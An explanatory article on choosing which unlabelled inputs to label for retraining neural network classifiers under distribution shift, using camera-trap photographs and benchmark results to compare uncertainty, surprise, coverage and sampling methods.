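# Test selection and retraining under distribution shift

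## Why must someone choose which inputs to label?

Test selection is the practice of choosing, from a large stock of new, unlabelled inputs, the few that people will label in order to find and correct a trained neural network's errors. The name comes from software engineering, where researchers treat a network much like any other program that passes its tests, goes into use, meets untested conditions, and needs maintenance. Maintaining a network usually means training it further, which requires labels. The inputs often take almost no effort to collect, but each label takes up somebody's time.

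In wildlife monitoring, images take much less effort to collect than to label. Ecologists set up camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or movement, and somebody then has to identify the animal, if any, in each photograph. This is slow because no photographer framed the shot, as *The iWildCam 2019 Challenge Dataset* (2019) points out, so the animal may be off-centre, blurred, badly lit or too near the lens. Wildlife, weather and vegetation determine how quickly images accumulate, and false triggers add more, according to the review *Eyes in the Wild and Minds in the Loop*. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026) reports that one processing platform received about four million images a week at its peak, and describes projects in which small expert teams labelled hundreds of thousands or even millions of images by hand.

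An image classifier can do much of that work. It is a neural network that takes a photograph x and returns a probability for each class it covers, say 0.48 for ocelot, 0.45 for gray fox and small amounts for everything else. These predicted class probabilities, written p₁(x), p₂(x) and so on, add up to one, and the class with the largest is the network's prediction. People train the classifier by adjusting its internal weights until its predictions match the labels in a training set, a collection of photographs that experts have already identified. A near tie, like the one between ocelot and gray fox, is a sign of uncertainty, and many selection methods start from it.

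A network can become less accurate when the cameras change. In *WILDS*, a set of benchmarks for networks in changed conditions, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier on 129,809 photographs from 243 camera traps and tested it on photographs from 48 others. There were 182 classes, one of them "empty". Its accuracy was 75.7 per cent on new photographs from the old cameras and 71.6 per cent on photographs from the new ones. Accuracy can hide poor recognition of animals, because about a third of all the photographs contain none and a network can score well by recognising empty frames. The macro F1 score, which fell from 47.0 to 31.0, rates each class separately on both misses and false alarms and then averages over the classes, so a rare cat counts for as much as a common antelope. Koh and colleagues suspect that the network had tied particular species to particular places. They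 also tried three training methods meant to cope with such differences, but none clearly beat ordinary training.

More data and larger models help at some sites and not at others. The species classifier in *Improving the accessibility and transferability of machine learning algorithms* was trained on images from ten American states and reached 96.8 per cent accuracy, but its accuracy on data sets from elsewhere ranged from 36 to 91 per cent. In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested BioCLIP 2, a large model trained on biological images and text, at 546 camera traps without any training on those sites. Its accuracy exceeded 90 per cent at 161 of them and was between 50 and 80 per cent at another 162.

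Somebody has to label photographs from the new cameras, but retraining a model on those labels can make it less accurate. When Jeon and colleagues simply retrained BioCLIP 2 on every labelled image a site had produced so far, its accuracy on the next period's images, averaged over 20 camera traps, fell from 75.8 to 53.2 per cent. They attribute the drop to the small number of examples, the scarcity of some species and further changes at the site. Updating only a small part of the network and compensating for scarce species raised accuracy to 82.2 per cent.

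### The pool and the budget

Hu, Guo and colleagues (2022) used the camera-trap photographs to study test selection in *An Empirical Study on Data Distribution-Aware Test Selection for Deep Learning Enhancement*. They randomly drew 10,000 of the 42,791 images taken by the 48 new traps as the candidate set, which is the pool of new inputs that a selection method chooses from without access to their labels. They kept another 12,791 as a test set to measure the outcome. The labelling budget is the number or share of candidates that someone can label. For these photographs, Hu and colleagues used budgets of 3, 5 and 10 per cent, or 300, 500 and 1,000 images.

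Counting the budget in labels is a simplification, because some labels take longer than others. An expert can confirm a clear case in seconds, while a rare species or a half-hidden animal may need long study. McEwen, Zhang and Stowell (2026) note in *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* that selection methods often pick the ambiguous cases. Three hundred labels chosen for their difficulty may therefore take many more hours than three hundred chosen at random. Most experiments would not show this difference, because they reveal stored labels on request and count each one equally.

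### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

In-distribution (ID) data come from the same distribution as the training data, so they contain the same kinds of input, with the same labels, in the same proportions. Out-of-distribution (OOD) data come from a different distribution. In the camera-trap case, new photographs from the 243 old traps are ID and those from the 48 new traps are OOD. The OOD share is the percentage of the candidate set that is OOD. It is 100 per cent in the split above, but would be between 0 and 100 per cent for a reserve that kept its old cameras running and added a few new ones.

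In one common kind of distribution shift, the inputs change but the classes do not. For example, an ocelot in front of unfamiliar scrub is still an ocelot. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines this as covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes while P(y | x), the probability of label y for a given input, stays the same. Hu and colleagues produced such shifts by rotating, shearing, moving, rescaling or brightening images, or changing their contrast. They also used two adversarial attacks, which make tiny changes to an image that are calculated to mislead the network.

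Class frequencies can change too. Zhang and colleagues built a skewed collection of handwritten digits in which about 34 per cent were zeros, while sevens, eights and nines made up 2 per cent each. The digits themselves look the same as before, so P(x | y) stays fixed and only P(y) changes. This is called label shift, and it doesn't always reduce accuracy. A small network correctly read 98.68 per cent of the ordinary test digits and 98.97 per cent of a test set in which half the digits came from the skewed collection. But a classifier that is weak on some species would be less accurate at a site where those species are common.

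The new data may also contain classes that the network never trained on. *The iWildCam 2018 Challenge Dataset* (2019) left this problem for later and tested only whether models could recognize the same species against new backgrounds. *Scout* (2026) describes a camera-trap system that learns new species during deployment. Hu and colleagues included one such case in their study, using Newsgroups, a collection of messages from 20 discussion groups. They treated ten groups as ID and the other ten as OOD.

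How much damage a shift does depends heavily on its kind, as Hu and colleagues' measurements before any retraining make clear:

| Data (network) | What differs in the OOD data | Accuracy, all ID | Accuracy, all OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits (LeNet-5) | Altered images, average over the alterations | 98.90% | 36.23% |
| CIFAR-10, small colour photographs (ResNet-20) | Altered images, average over the alterations | 85.79% | 46.90% |
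| IMDb, film reviews (LSTM) | Reviews from other sources | 86.06% | 68.36% |
| Newsgroups (NN) | New topics | 86.70% | 0.40% |

The accuracies for mixed data lie almost exactly on a straight line between those for purely in-distribution and purely OOD data, because accuracy on a mixture is the weighted average of accuracy on its parts. The steady decline as the OOD share grows follows from this averaging, so the informative experimental result is the size of the drop on purely OOD data.

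Real shifts rarely involve only one kind of change. A new camera trap brings both a new background and a new mix of species. Jeon and colleagues found that both also changed greatly over time at traps that never moved, so even an old camera can produce unfamiliar data.

In test selection, out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs are usually valid ones that the network ought to handle, like a tilted digit or an ocelot in poor light. The term can mislead readers who know it from OOD detection, where a model often has to tell two unrelated data sets apart, such as digits and pictures of clothing, so that the system can reject the foreign inputs. A system can also decline to classify valid inputs. Koh and colleagues describe selective prediction, in which a network abstains when its confidence is low and a human expert decides instead. But this does not change the network, the expert has to keep deciding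 the low-confidence inputs, and Koh and colleagues warn that the abstention rate is hard to keep steady when the data shift.

### The problem stated formally

Let f be the trained network, U the candidate set and b the budget. Someone picks a subset S of U, labels it, and trains f for a few more epochs (passes through the training data), which gives a new network f_S. The task is then:

> Choose S ⊆ U with |S| ≤ b to maximise accuracy(f_S, T_new), while accuracy(f_S, T_old) stays close to accuracy(f, T_old).

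T_new is a separate set of inputs with the same mixture of ID and OOD data as the candidate set, and T_old is ordinary test data from the original distribution. Hu and colleagues keep the network's architecture and training settings unchanged. In their main study, they retrain for only 5 or 10 epochs and vary the OOD share of the candidate set and T_new together, from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten.

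That matching of shares and sources limits what we can conclude from a good result. In the camera-trap version, the candidates and the test photographs come from the same 48 new traps, so a gain shows that the network has adapted to those traps, but not how well it would do at any other. T_new must also exclude the inputs used for retraining, because the network could otherwise score well by memorising them. Zhang and colleagues meet this condition differently, by testing on the candidates left after selection, so each method is tested on a slightly different set.

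The clause about old data is less precise than it looks. Hu and colleagues' formula mentions only the new data. They call for high accuracy on both old and new data in their discussion and experiments, but they report the two accuracies separately and don't specify how much of one may be traded for the other. A reserve might accept lower accuracy on old data if it has taken down its old cameras, but not if it still runs them.

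Nobody can compute exactly which set of inputs is best to label. There are about 10²⁴² ways to pick 100 inputs out of 10,000, and comparing them would require retraining a network for each. It would also require labels for the whole pool, which selection is meant to avoid paying for. Every selection method is therefore a guess, made before any labels arrive, about which labels will be useful.

### Three uses for a labelled set

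Retraining is only one reason to label a few inputs out of many, and a set that is perfect for one purpose can fail at another. Suppose a network would classify 7,000 of 10,000 candidate inputs correctly, and the budget covers labels for 100 of them.

The ideal set for exposing errors is any 100 of the 3,000 inputs that the network gets wrong, so its accuracy on that set is zero. The ideal set for estimating accuracy is one on which the network gets exactly 70 right. A set for retraining is judged by how well the network does on other data afterwards, not by how many of the 100 it gets right. Zhang and colleagues define the three objectives similarly, as minimising accuracy on the selected set, minimising the difference between accuracy on that set and on the whole pool, and maximising accuracy after retraining.

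Hu and colleagues list only two uses. They treat exposing errors and retraining as a single job: finding inputs that the network probably misclassifies, then training on them. This assumes that the inputs that reveal the most mistakes also improve the network most when it is retrained on them.

Retraining a network and estimating its accuracy call for different labels, which matters to anyone with a fixed budget. McEwen and colleagues point out that labels chosen for uncertainty cluster around hard cases, so an error rate computed from them is too high. Without a correction, these labels cannot be used to check the network, and a project has to split its budget between training and validation. A team that spends all 300 of its labels on retraining will have no reliable measure of how well the retrained network works. Researchers have also developed active testing, which selects the outputs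 an expert should check to get a precise accuracy estimate from as few labels as possible.

### Test selection and active learning

Machine learning has an older technique for saving labels, active learning, in which the current state of a model guides the choice of what to label next while the model is still being built. It can save a great deal. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) cites a case in which it matched the best accuracy then known on 3.2 million camera-trap images with as few as 14,100 labels. Hu and colleagues draw the line between the two fields as follows:

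| | Test selection | Active learning |
|---|---|---|
| Starting network | Well trained already | At an early stage |
| Rounds | One, with a few epochs of retraining | Many, each with a full course of training |
| Goal | Improve an existing network with a little new data | Match a network trained on the entire pool |

Retraining after test selection is sometimes hard to distinguish from active learning. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Active Learning*, from the same research group, describe it as active learning with a single stage, carried out after training and on new data, and they use the same selection rules for both. Their starting points are also becoming more similar. McEwen and colleagues report that active learning now often begins from a capable pretrained model and skips the usual warm-up on random examples. Test selection, in turn, does not always begin from a well-trained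 model. Hu and colleagues include camera-trap networks that were trained on only 1,000 or 2,000 photographs and were right about a third of the time before any retraining.

The most important practical difference between active learning and test selection is the number of rounds. Active learning on wildlife data commonly labels 20 to 100 inputs per batch and updates the model before choosing the next batch, so later choices can use what the model learned from earlier labels. Test selection, as Hu and colleagues define it, chooses all the inputs at once, using the original network's outputs. If most of the pool is unfamiliar to that network, the selection relies mostly on outputs for inputs it handles badly.

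## How do selection methods score unlabelled inputs?

Without labels, a selection method can use only the inputs and what the network computes from them. The simplest methods use the predicted class probabilities. Others use the network's activations, which are the numbers its artificial neurons produce for each input, and a few use only the inputs.

Most of the methods below select inputs with uncertain predictions, inputs unlike the network's training data, or a small set that resembles the whole candidate set. Hybrids such as distribution-aware test selection (DAT) combine two of these aims. Someone with a labelling budget will probably care more about these aims than about technique, which is largely how Zhang and colleagues sort 15 methods into six types. Their scheme puts two clustering methods under one heading, although one selects inputs with highly uncertain predictions and the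 other selects typical inputs.

Some methods score inputs one at a time, so someone can sort the candidates by score and label the top of the list. This is fast, but the scores don't reveal duplicates. If a camera trap takes ten nearly identical frames of one half-hidden animal, all ten get nearly the same score. When one makes the list, the others probably do too, and an expert labels the same animal ten times. Methods that score a whole set can avoid this, but they need a way to search the enormous number of possible sets.

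### Uncertain inputs

Entropy, a measure from information theory, is high when the network spreads its probability evenly over the classes:

> H(x) = −Σᵢ pᵢ(x) log pᵢ(x)

The sum runs over all N classes, and a class with probability zero adds nothing to it. H is zero if the network assigns all its probability to one class, and has its maximum, log N, if all classes are equally likely. To select by entropy, one runs the network on every candidate, sorts the candidates by H and labels the first b. The base of the logarithm does not affect the order, and the figures below use natural logarithms.

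Feng, Wan and colleagues (2019), in *DeepGini*, proposed a similar score that needs no logarithms:

> DeepGini(x) = 1 − Σᵢ pᵢ(x)²

Feng and colleagues explain DeepGini with a bag of shapes. If half the shapes are triangles and half are circles, the chance of drawing the same shape twice, with replacement, is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. With nine triangles to every circle, the chance is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. DeepGini treats the predicted probabilities as the contents of the bag, and its score is the chance that two draws give different classes. Feng and colleagues prove that the score has a single maximum, 1 − 1/N for N classes, which occurs when all the classes are equally probable.

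A network may be unsure about many different pairs of classes, and a plain ranking can take most of its inputs from one of them. Shen, Li and colleagues, in *Multiple-Boundary Clustering and Prioritization to Promote Neural Network Retraining*, designed MCP to spread the labels more evenly. The boundaries in its name are decision boundaries, where the network's prediction switches from one class to another. As Hu and colleagues describe the method, it first runs the network on each candidate and finds the two most probable classes. All candidates with the same top two classes form one cluster, such as the photographs that hover between ocelot and gray fox. Within each cluster, MCP computes a ratio:

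> r(x) = (highest class probability) ÷ (second-highest class probability)

MCP then takes equal numbers of inputs from the non-empty clusters, starting with the closest ties. Ratios near 1 must come first, because Hu and colleagues explain that a near tie marks an input close to the boundary. They also call the ratio the input's priority and write that MCP selects inputs with high priorities, which, read literally, would put the clearest cases first. According to *A Highly Efficient Diversity-based Input Selection for DNN Improvement Using VLMs* (2026), the even selection keeps MCP from taking redundant inputs from crowded regions.

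The three methods can disagree even on a handful of inputs. Here are four photographs and a network that knows only ocelots, gray foxes and bobcats:

| Predicted probabilities | Entropy | DeepGini | MCP ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 1.03 | 0.62 | 1.67 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.69 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| (0.7, 0.16, 0.14) | 0.82 | 0.46 | 4.38 |
| (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | 0.11 | 0.04 | 98 |

Entropy and DeepGini both rank the first photograph above the second. MCP ranks the second higher because its top two classes are exactly tied, and MCP uses only the top two probabilities. Both photographs belong to the same cluster, so their ratios can be compared directly. The ratios matter less across clusters, since an input in a sparse cluster can be selected for labelling ahead of a much more closely tied input in a crowded one.

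If the network's probabilities are accurate, the first two photographs each have a 0.5 chance of being misclassified, because its best guess has a probability of 0.5 in both cases. Entropy and DeepGini rank the first photograph higher only because the other half of its probability is split between two species. DeepGini measures how mixed the probabilities are, although Feng and colleagues present it as a measure of the likelihood of misclassification. That likelihood is one minus the highest probability, again if the probabilities are accurate.

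Feng and colleagues also describe entropy as almost equivalent to DeepGini. With two classes, such as positive and negative film reviews, the two methods produce exactly the same order, because both scores depend only on how close the larger probability is to 0.5. With three classes they can differ. In the table, DeepGini puts the exact tie second and entropy puts it third. The rankings can differ much more with many classes, because entropy is far more sensitive to a long tail of tiny probabilities. If a network with 182 classes, like the camera-trap classifier, gives one species a probability of 0.9 and divides the remaining 0.1 evenly among the other 181, entropy scores the photograph 0.84, which is higher than the 0.69 it gives an exact tie between two species. DeepGini reverses the order, scoring the first photograph 0.19 and the tie 0.50.

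MCP has its own difficulty with many classes. Ten classes make 45 possible pairs, each with its own cluster, and a budget of 300 labels can cover every cluster several times. But 182 classes make 16,471 pairs, which is more than the 10,000 photographs in the candidate set. Many of those clusters will be empty, but if more than 300 contain photographs, the budget is too small to label one from each, and MCP needs another rule for choosing which clusters to skip.

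The fourth photograph shows a weakness that all three methods share. Suppose the animal is a gray fox, and the network has given ocelot a probability of 0.98. Labelling the photograph would reveal a serious error, but entropy, DeepGini and MCP all rank it last. Such cases might be rare on familiar data but may not be on unfamiliar data, because, as *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (2019) points out, the confidence of a network that predicts poorly in its new setting cannot be trusted. The problem is worse for a species the network has never seen, because the network can only divide its probability among the classes it knows. All of those classes are wrong, and the network can still put nearly all of the probability on one of them.

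These methods are popular partly because they take little compute. They run the network once per candidate and then sort the candidates, and sorting n candidates takes time proportional to n log n. Feng and colleagues ranked 10,000 handwritten digits in 0.45 seconds. The methods also need only the network's output probabilities, so a team can use them even when the supplier keeps the network's internal workings secret.

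### Inputs unlike the training data

A network's earlier layers may contain signs of trouble that don't show in its output probabilities. *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* (2018) introduced a family of measures to detect such signs. They use an input's activation trace, α(x), the list of activations it produces in a chosen set of neurons, usually one layer. If the layer has 100 neurons, the trace is a point in a 100-dimensional space. Training inputs of the same class tend to gather in the same region of that space, and the measures calculate how far a new input is from them.

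The version that matters here is distance-based surprise adequacy, or DSA. It works as follows:

1. Run the network on the whole training set and store each input's trace and predicted class.
2. Run it on a new input x. Among the training inputs with the same predicted class as x, find the one whose trace is nearest, and call it x_a.
3. Starting from x_a, find the nearest training trace with any other predicted class, and call that input x_b.
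4. Divide the first distance by the second:

> DSA(x) = ‖α(x) − α(x_a)‖ ÷ ‖α(x_a) − α(x_b)‖

Suppose the network classifies a new photograph as an ocelot. Its trace lies 2 units from the nearest training ocelot, and that ocelot lies 4 units from the nearest training photograph of anything else, so DSA is 2/4 = 0.5. If the new trace were 6 units from the same ocelot, DSA would be 6/4 = 1.5. The division adjusts for how tightly the classes are packed, since a gap of 2 units means more where another species is 3 units away than where it is 30 units away.

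DSA uses the probabilities directly only to determine the predicted class. It can therefore pick out the fox that the network confidently took for an ocelot, provided that the fox's trace lies far from those of the training ocelots. If the trace falls among them, DSA is low and misses the error. A high DSA does not necessarily mean that an input is near the class boundary, although the original paper presents DSA partly as a measure of that closeness. The second distance is measured from x_a, not from the new input, so a photograph 2 units from x_a in the direction of the foxes gets the same score as one 2 units from x_a in the opposite direction, even though only the first is near the boundary.

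An input can also be surprising without being useful. *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* gives the example of a traffic sign shown to a classifier of animal photographs. The paper therefore argues for a set of inputs that ranges from familiar to surprising, up to some limit, rather than only the most surprising ones. In its retraining experiment, the researchers drew 100 images at random from surprise ranges of different widths. Hu and colleagues instead use DSA to select the inputs with the highest scores for labelling, so evidence about one policy doesn't automatically apply to the other.

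DSA takes much more computation than reading off probabilities. It needs the original training data, or at least the stored traces, and it compares each candidate or its reference point with every training input. For 10,000 candidates and the 129,809 training photographs in the camera-trap study, that means computing about 1.3 billion distances. *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy* (Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella, 2021) presents a rewrite of the software that runs up to 97 per cent faster, but the number of distances still grows with the size of both sets.

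They therefore also tried comparing candidates with only part of the training data. One option draws that part at random. Another keeps the least surprising training inputs from each class, which removes unusual ones. This could make the scores more reliable as well as faster to compute, because DSA depends on single nearest neighbours, and one odd training photograph can make a strange new one look familiar. The third option removes one of any two training inputs whose traces are almost identical, since the other gives nearly the same distances.

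Weiss and colleagues warn that the choice of layer can greatly change how well the scores separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs. They also found that the scores can depend heavily on chance in training. Two copies of the same network, trained from different random starting weights, may be equally accurate but give high surprise scores to different inputs.

### Sets that resemble the pool

Random selection picks b candidates to label, with every possible set of b candidates equally likely. It doesn't use the network and takes almost no computation. Researchers usually include it as a baseline, but it is also useful because the chosen set tends to have roughly the same make-up as the pool.

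If 90 per cent of 10,000 candidates are out-of-distribution, a random selection of 300 will contain about 270 such inputs, and between 260 and 280 in about 95 per cent of draws. Nobody needs to know which inputs are out-of-distribution to get this result. Random selection also roughly preserves the proportions of classes, backgrounds, cameras and any other feature of the data, including features that nobody recorded.

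A random sample represents rare inputs least reliably. If a species appears in 50 of the 10,000 photographs, a random sample of 300 will contain one or two of them on average, and has about a 22 per cent chance of containing none. Random selection also doesn't avoid inputs that the network already handles well. If the network is right on 95 per cent of a familiar pool, only about 15 of the 300 labels would reveal an error.

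Cross-entropy sampling, or CES, tries to match the pool more closely than chance would. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* introduced it as a way to estimate a network's accuracy from few labels, not as a way to retrain it. A random sample gives an estimate that is correct on average, but it varies from one sample to the next. To see how matching helps, let c be 1 when the network classifies an input correctly and 0 when it doesn't, and let Z be some description of the input that anyone can compute without a label. The variance of c then splits into two parts:

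> Var(c) = E[Var(c | Z)] + Var(E[c | Z])

If the sample contains each description in the same proportion as the pool, variation between inputs with different descriptions no longer adds to the error of the estimate, and only variation among inputs with the same description remains. The method therefore needs a description that predicts well whether the network is right. The network's confidence is unreliable when the data have shifted, so CES uses the activations of the last hidden layer, on the argument that these change less than the predictions do in a new setting.

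CES divides the output range of each neuron in that layer into 20 equal sections. It then counts what share of the pool U falls into each section k of neuron i, written P_U,i(k), and does the same for the selected set S. The cross entropy, averaged over all m neurons, measures how badly the two sets of shares match:

> CE(S) = −(1/m) Σᵢ Σₖ P_U,i(k) log P_S,i(k)

For example, suppose a neuron has two sections, with 70 per cent of the pool in the low section and 30 per cent in the high one. A sample with the same 70:30 split has a cross entropy of 0.61, compared with 0.69 for an even split and 0.76 for a 90:10 split, so the sample that matches the pool has the lowest value. Software has to handle empty sections separately because the logarithm of zero is infinite.

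CES starts with 30 randomly chosen inputs. At each step, it draws 300 random groups of five inputs and adds the group that gives the lowest cross entropy for the enlarged set, until it reaches the labelling budget. With a budget of 300 labels, it takes 54 steps and compares 16,200 groups. Two runs can produce different sets because the starting inputs and the groups are both random.

CES matches the sample to the pool one neuron at a time, on the assumption that neurons in the last hidden layer are nearly independent. When they aren't, a sample can match every neuron and still miss whole kinds of input. For example, suppose two neurons are each high half the time, and all four combinations of high and low are equally common in the pool. A sample that is half "both high" and half "both low" matches each neuron perfectly but leaves out the two combinations that make up the other half of the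 pool. CES also gives no special weight to errors, so, as with random selection, most of its labels go to the most common kinds of input.

PACE (practical accuracy estimation) looks for resemblance in a different way. According to *DeepSample* (2024), a study of how to estimate accuracy by sampling, PACE clusters the inputs and then picks representatives of the clusters. It picks more from larger clusters, so a common kind of photograph gets more labels than an uncommon one. It sets aside part of the budget for inputs that fit no cluster, favouring those far from the inputs already chosen. The result depends on how the inputs are clustered. If the algorithm groups photographs by background when the network's errors depend on the animal, typical members of each group may reveal little about where the network fails.

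Hu and colleagues list CES among the methods that need class probabilities and describe DSA as the one method in their study that also works for regression, where a network predicts a number such as a steering angle. The original definitions contradict both descriptions. CES uses only the last hidden layer, which was chosen partly because regression networks don't readily supply confidence values. DSA needs classes to measure its second distance, and both Weiss and colleagues and *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization* (2022) restrict it to classification. The mix-up doesn't affect Hu and colleagues' experiments, which involve only classification, but it matters to anyone choosing a method for another kind of network.

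### Varied sets

Coverage methods borrow an idea from ordinary software testing, where programmers try to run every part of a program at least once. *DeepGauge* (2018) adapted it to networks with k-multisection neuron coverage, or KMNC. For each neuron, one records the lowest and highest output during training and divides the interval between them into k equal sections. The coverage of a set of inputs is then:

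> KMNC(S) = (number of sections that S reaches) ÷ (k × number of neurons)

This resembles the counting in CES, except that KMNC counts every section once, while CES weights each section in proportion to how many candidates fall into it. A set with high coverage is therefore spread out evenly and may look very different from the pool.

KMNC cannot rank inputs one at a time. Feng and colleagues observe that almost all inputs have the same coverage on their own, because each reaches at most one section of each neuron. To select with KMNC, one has to pick the input that reaches the most new sections, update the count and repeat. Ordering 10,000 digits this way took Feng and colleagues about nine and a half hours for a network with 258 neurons and k set to 1,000 sections per neuron. With 10,000 sections per neuron, the program hadn't finished after twelve hours. A team that can label only b inputs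 could stop after b picks, which would save much of that time. On shifted data, KMNC also doesn't count activations outside a neuron's training range, because they fall in none of its sections. *DeepGauge* defines a separate measure, neuron boundary coverage, for those cases.

Geometric diversity leaves the tested network out of the calculation. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) describes each image by its features in VGG-16, a separate network that had already learned from a collection of over 14 million labelled photographs. After rescaling each feature to run from zero to one, the method puts the features of the selected images into a matrix V_S, with one row per image, and computes a determinant:

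> G(S) = det(V_S V_Sᵀ)

The score equals the squared volume of the solid whose edges are the rows of the feature matrix, with one row per image. With two images and two features, rows of (1, 0) and (0, 1) form a square and score 1. Rows of (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) point in more similar directions and score 0.36. Two identical rows score zero because they enclose no area. Volume is therefore stricter than a simple measure of spread such as the standard deviation. Two tight clumps of images that are far apart have a large standard deviation even though they contain only two kinds of picture, but the near-duplicates within each clump shrink the volume almost to zero.

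The score is zero for any set that contains two identical images, so exact duplicates have to be removed first. It is also zero when a set has more images than features, which can be fixed by taking the features from a VGG-16 layer that has more of them. The paper also uses the logarithm of the determinant, because the determinant itself can become too large for a computer to store.

G(S) measures the variety of an already chosen set, and the paper leaves open how best to choose one. Using it for selection requires a search, such as comparing many candidate sets and keeping the one with the largest volume. The measure also does not show where the tested network goes wrong. A set of very different photographs can have a large volume even if the network classifies all of them correctly, which is why hybrids such as DeepGD pair geometric diversity with an uncertainty score.

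## Do the inputs that expose the most errors make the best training data?

Many selection methods look for inputs that the network misclassifies, on the assumption that these are the best inputs for retraining. Zhang and colleagues measured error finding and retraining separately in their 2026 benchmark. The method that found by far the most classification errors gave the worst average result after retraining.

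The benchmark compares 15 methods, including random selection, on four kinds of data: handwritten digits, film reviews, malicious and harmless Android apps, and road images from which a network predicts a steering angle. Combining these data with 13 networks gives 30 settings. In 13 settings, the candidates are ordinary test data. In the other 17, half the candidates are ID and half are OOD, with one of five kinds of shift: corruption such as blur or noise, adversarial changes, a different natural source, the passage of time, or altered class frequencies. For the time shift, a network trained on apps from 2017 classified apps from 2018 or 2019.

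Each method chose 50, 100, 150 and 200 inputs in turn. The figures below are averages over these four budgets, so they correspond to 125 labels. Zhang and colleagues ran DSA, DeepGini, entropy, MCP and DAT only on the 22 classification settings, because they don't work for regression. For those 22 settings, the averages for five of the methods are:

| Method | Errors among 125 labels | Error in estimated accuracy (points) | Change in accuracy after retraining (points) |
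|---|---|---|---|
| DSA | 105.1 | 73.1 | −0.28 |
| DeepGini | 59.1 | 35.9 | +3.59 |
| Entropy | 58.6 | 35.5 | +3.69 |
| Random | 15.6 | 2.0 | about +4 |
| KMNC | 13.5 | 6.7 | +4.37 |

KMNC, the coverage method, has the highest average gain of the 15 methods on classification, although it finds slightly fewer errors than random selection. Its lead over random selection in average gain is too small to be meaningful. Much of every method's average comes from one setting, the adversarial digits, where several methods gained more than 35 points.

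### What happened to DSA

DSA's average of −0.28 combines very different results. Retraining on the inputs it selected lowered accuracy in 10 of the 22 settings and raised it by 37 points on the adversarial digits. But DSA gained less than random selection in at least 20 of the 22 settings, so a few bad cases do not explain its poor performance.

DSA's worst result came from the 2019 Android data. At all four budgets, the network had misclassified every app that DSA selected. Retraining then lowered accuracy on the remaining apps by 27.9 points, from about 97 per cent to about 69. Random selection found about 5 errors among its 125 apps, and retraining raised accuracy by 0.76 points. On the 2018 data, DSA found 120 errors and accuracy fell by 23.3 points, while random selection found about 3 and accuracy rose by 0.57.

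The Android losses may occur because there are only two classes. If the network is wrong about every app in the retraining set, it can fit all the new labels by reversing its old answers, including the many that were right. The Android averages match those for retraining on new data alone, which would leave no original training data to counter this reversal. The film reviews also have two classes, but Zhang and colleagues retrained those networks on both old and new data, and DSA never lost more than 3.2 points there. They did not test this explanation directly.

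But a high share of errors cannot be the only reason a set is bad for retraining. STD, which selects a set of inputs whose features have a large standard deviation, lost about 14 points on both the 2018 and the 2019 Android data, even though it found only about four errors in each. Evidently, a set can also be bad for retraining because it is unusual in some other way.

A training set made up only of errors does not always do harm. In the adversarial digits setting, the network misread about half of the candidates, so errors were typical of that pool. All 125 inputs DSA chose were errors there too, yet its gain of 37.0 points was close to the 38.3 from random selection. On the 2019 apps, the network was wrong about fewer than 4 per cent of the candidates, so a set of only errors was very unlike the data the network would later classify.

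### A scoring rule that penalises finding errors

Zhang and colleagues test the retrained network on the candidates left after selection, which explains part of the gap between DSA and random selection. Every error that a method finds is therefore missing from the test set, so the test doesn't measure whether the network has learned to correct it.

Selecting errors for training leaves fewer for retraining to correct, which greatly reduces the measured accuracy gain when errors are scarce. One digit network, LeNet-4, misclassified about 321 of 10,000 ordinary digits. DSA selected about 79 of these errors and left about 242, while random selection took about 5 and left about 316. In both cases, the net improvement from retraining equalled about 81 per cent of the errors left. Accuracy rose more with random selection (2.60 points) than with DSA (1.99 points) because more errors were left to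 correct.

On the same digits with a smaller network, LeNet-1, the two methods are again almost equal by this calculation, at 78 per cent for DSA and 77 per cent for random selection. With LeNet-5, random selection still leads, at about 72 per cent to DSA's 57. A fixed test set, separate from the candidates, would avoid the problem. But the scoring rule cannot explain the Android losses, because removing 125 errors from a pool of 16,000 apps changes the starting accuracy by less than one percentage point.

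### Many errors with one cause

A count of errors can also exaggerate how much a set of labels reveals. Suppose one camera trap's lens has fogged up, and the network calls every animal in its photographs a gray fox. A hundred labels from that camera would expose a hundred errors but only one problem. *DeepGD* (2023) illustrates this with two subsets of equal size, one with many near-identical errors and the other with more varied ones. For the same reason, *CAFD* (2026) calls it highly misleading to compare methods by the number of failures they find.

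Researchers therefore try to count faults, meaning distinct causes of error. Nobody can look these up in a neural network as a programmer might find a faulty line of code, so they estimate them by grouping similar errors. Zhang and colleagues do this in three steps:

1. Describe each misclassified input by the features that a neural network extracts from it. They use ResNet-50 for images, RoBERTa for text and DeepDrebin for apps.
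2. Compress the features into fewer dimensions with UMAP, an algorithm that tries to keep similar inputs close together.
3. Group the inputs with DBSCAN, which looks for regions where points lie close together, and count each group as one fault.

*TEASMA* (2023) counts a fault as detected if the selected set contains at least one input from its group. *DeepGD* also adds the true and predicted classes to the features, so the groups depend on the kind of mistake as well as the look of the image. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* describes the result as an approximation that assumes errors in different groups have different causes.

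To test that assumption, Zhang and colleagues picked three groups at random for each kind of data. They retrained a network on 85 per cent of the inputs in one group, then tested it on the other 15 per cent and on all the other groups. If each group has its own cause, retraining should help mainly within the group:

| Data | Accuracy gain within the group (points) | Accuracy gain in other groups (points) |
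|---|---|---|
| Digits | 67 | 21 |
| Steering angles | 87 | 19 |
| Android apps | 81 | 32 |
| Film reviews | 79 | 16 |

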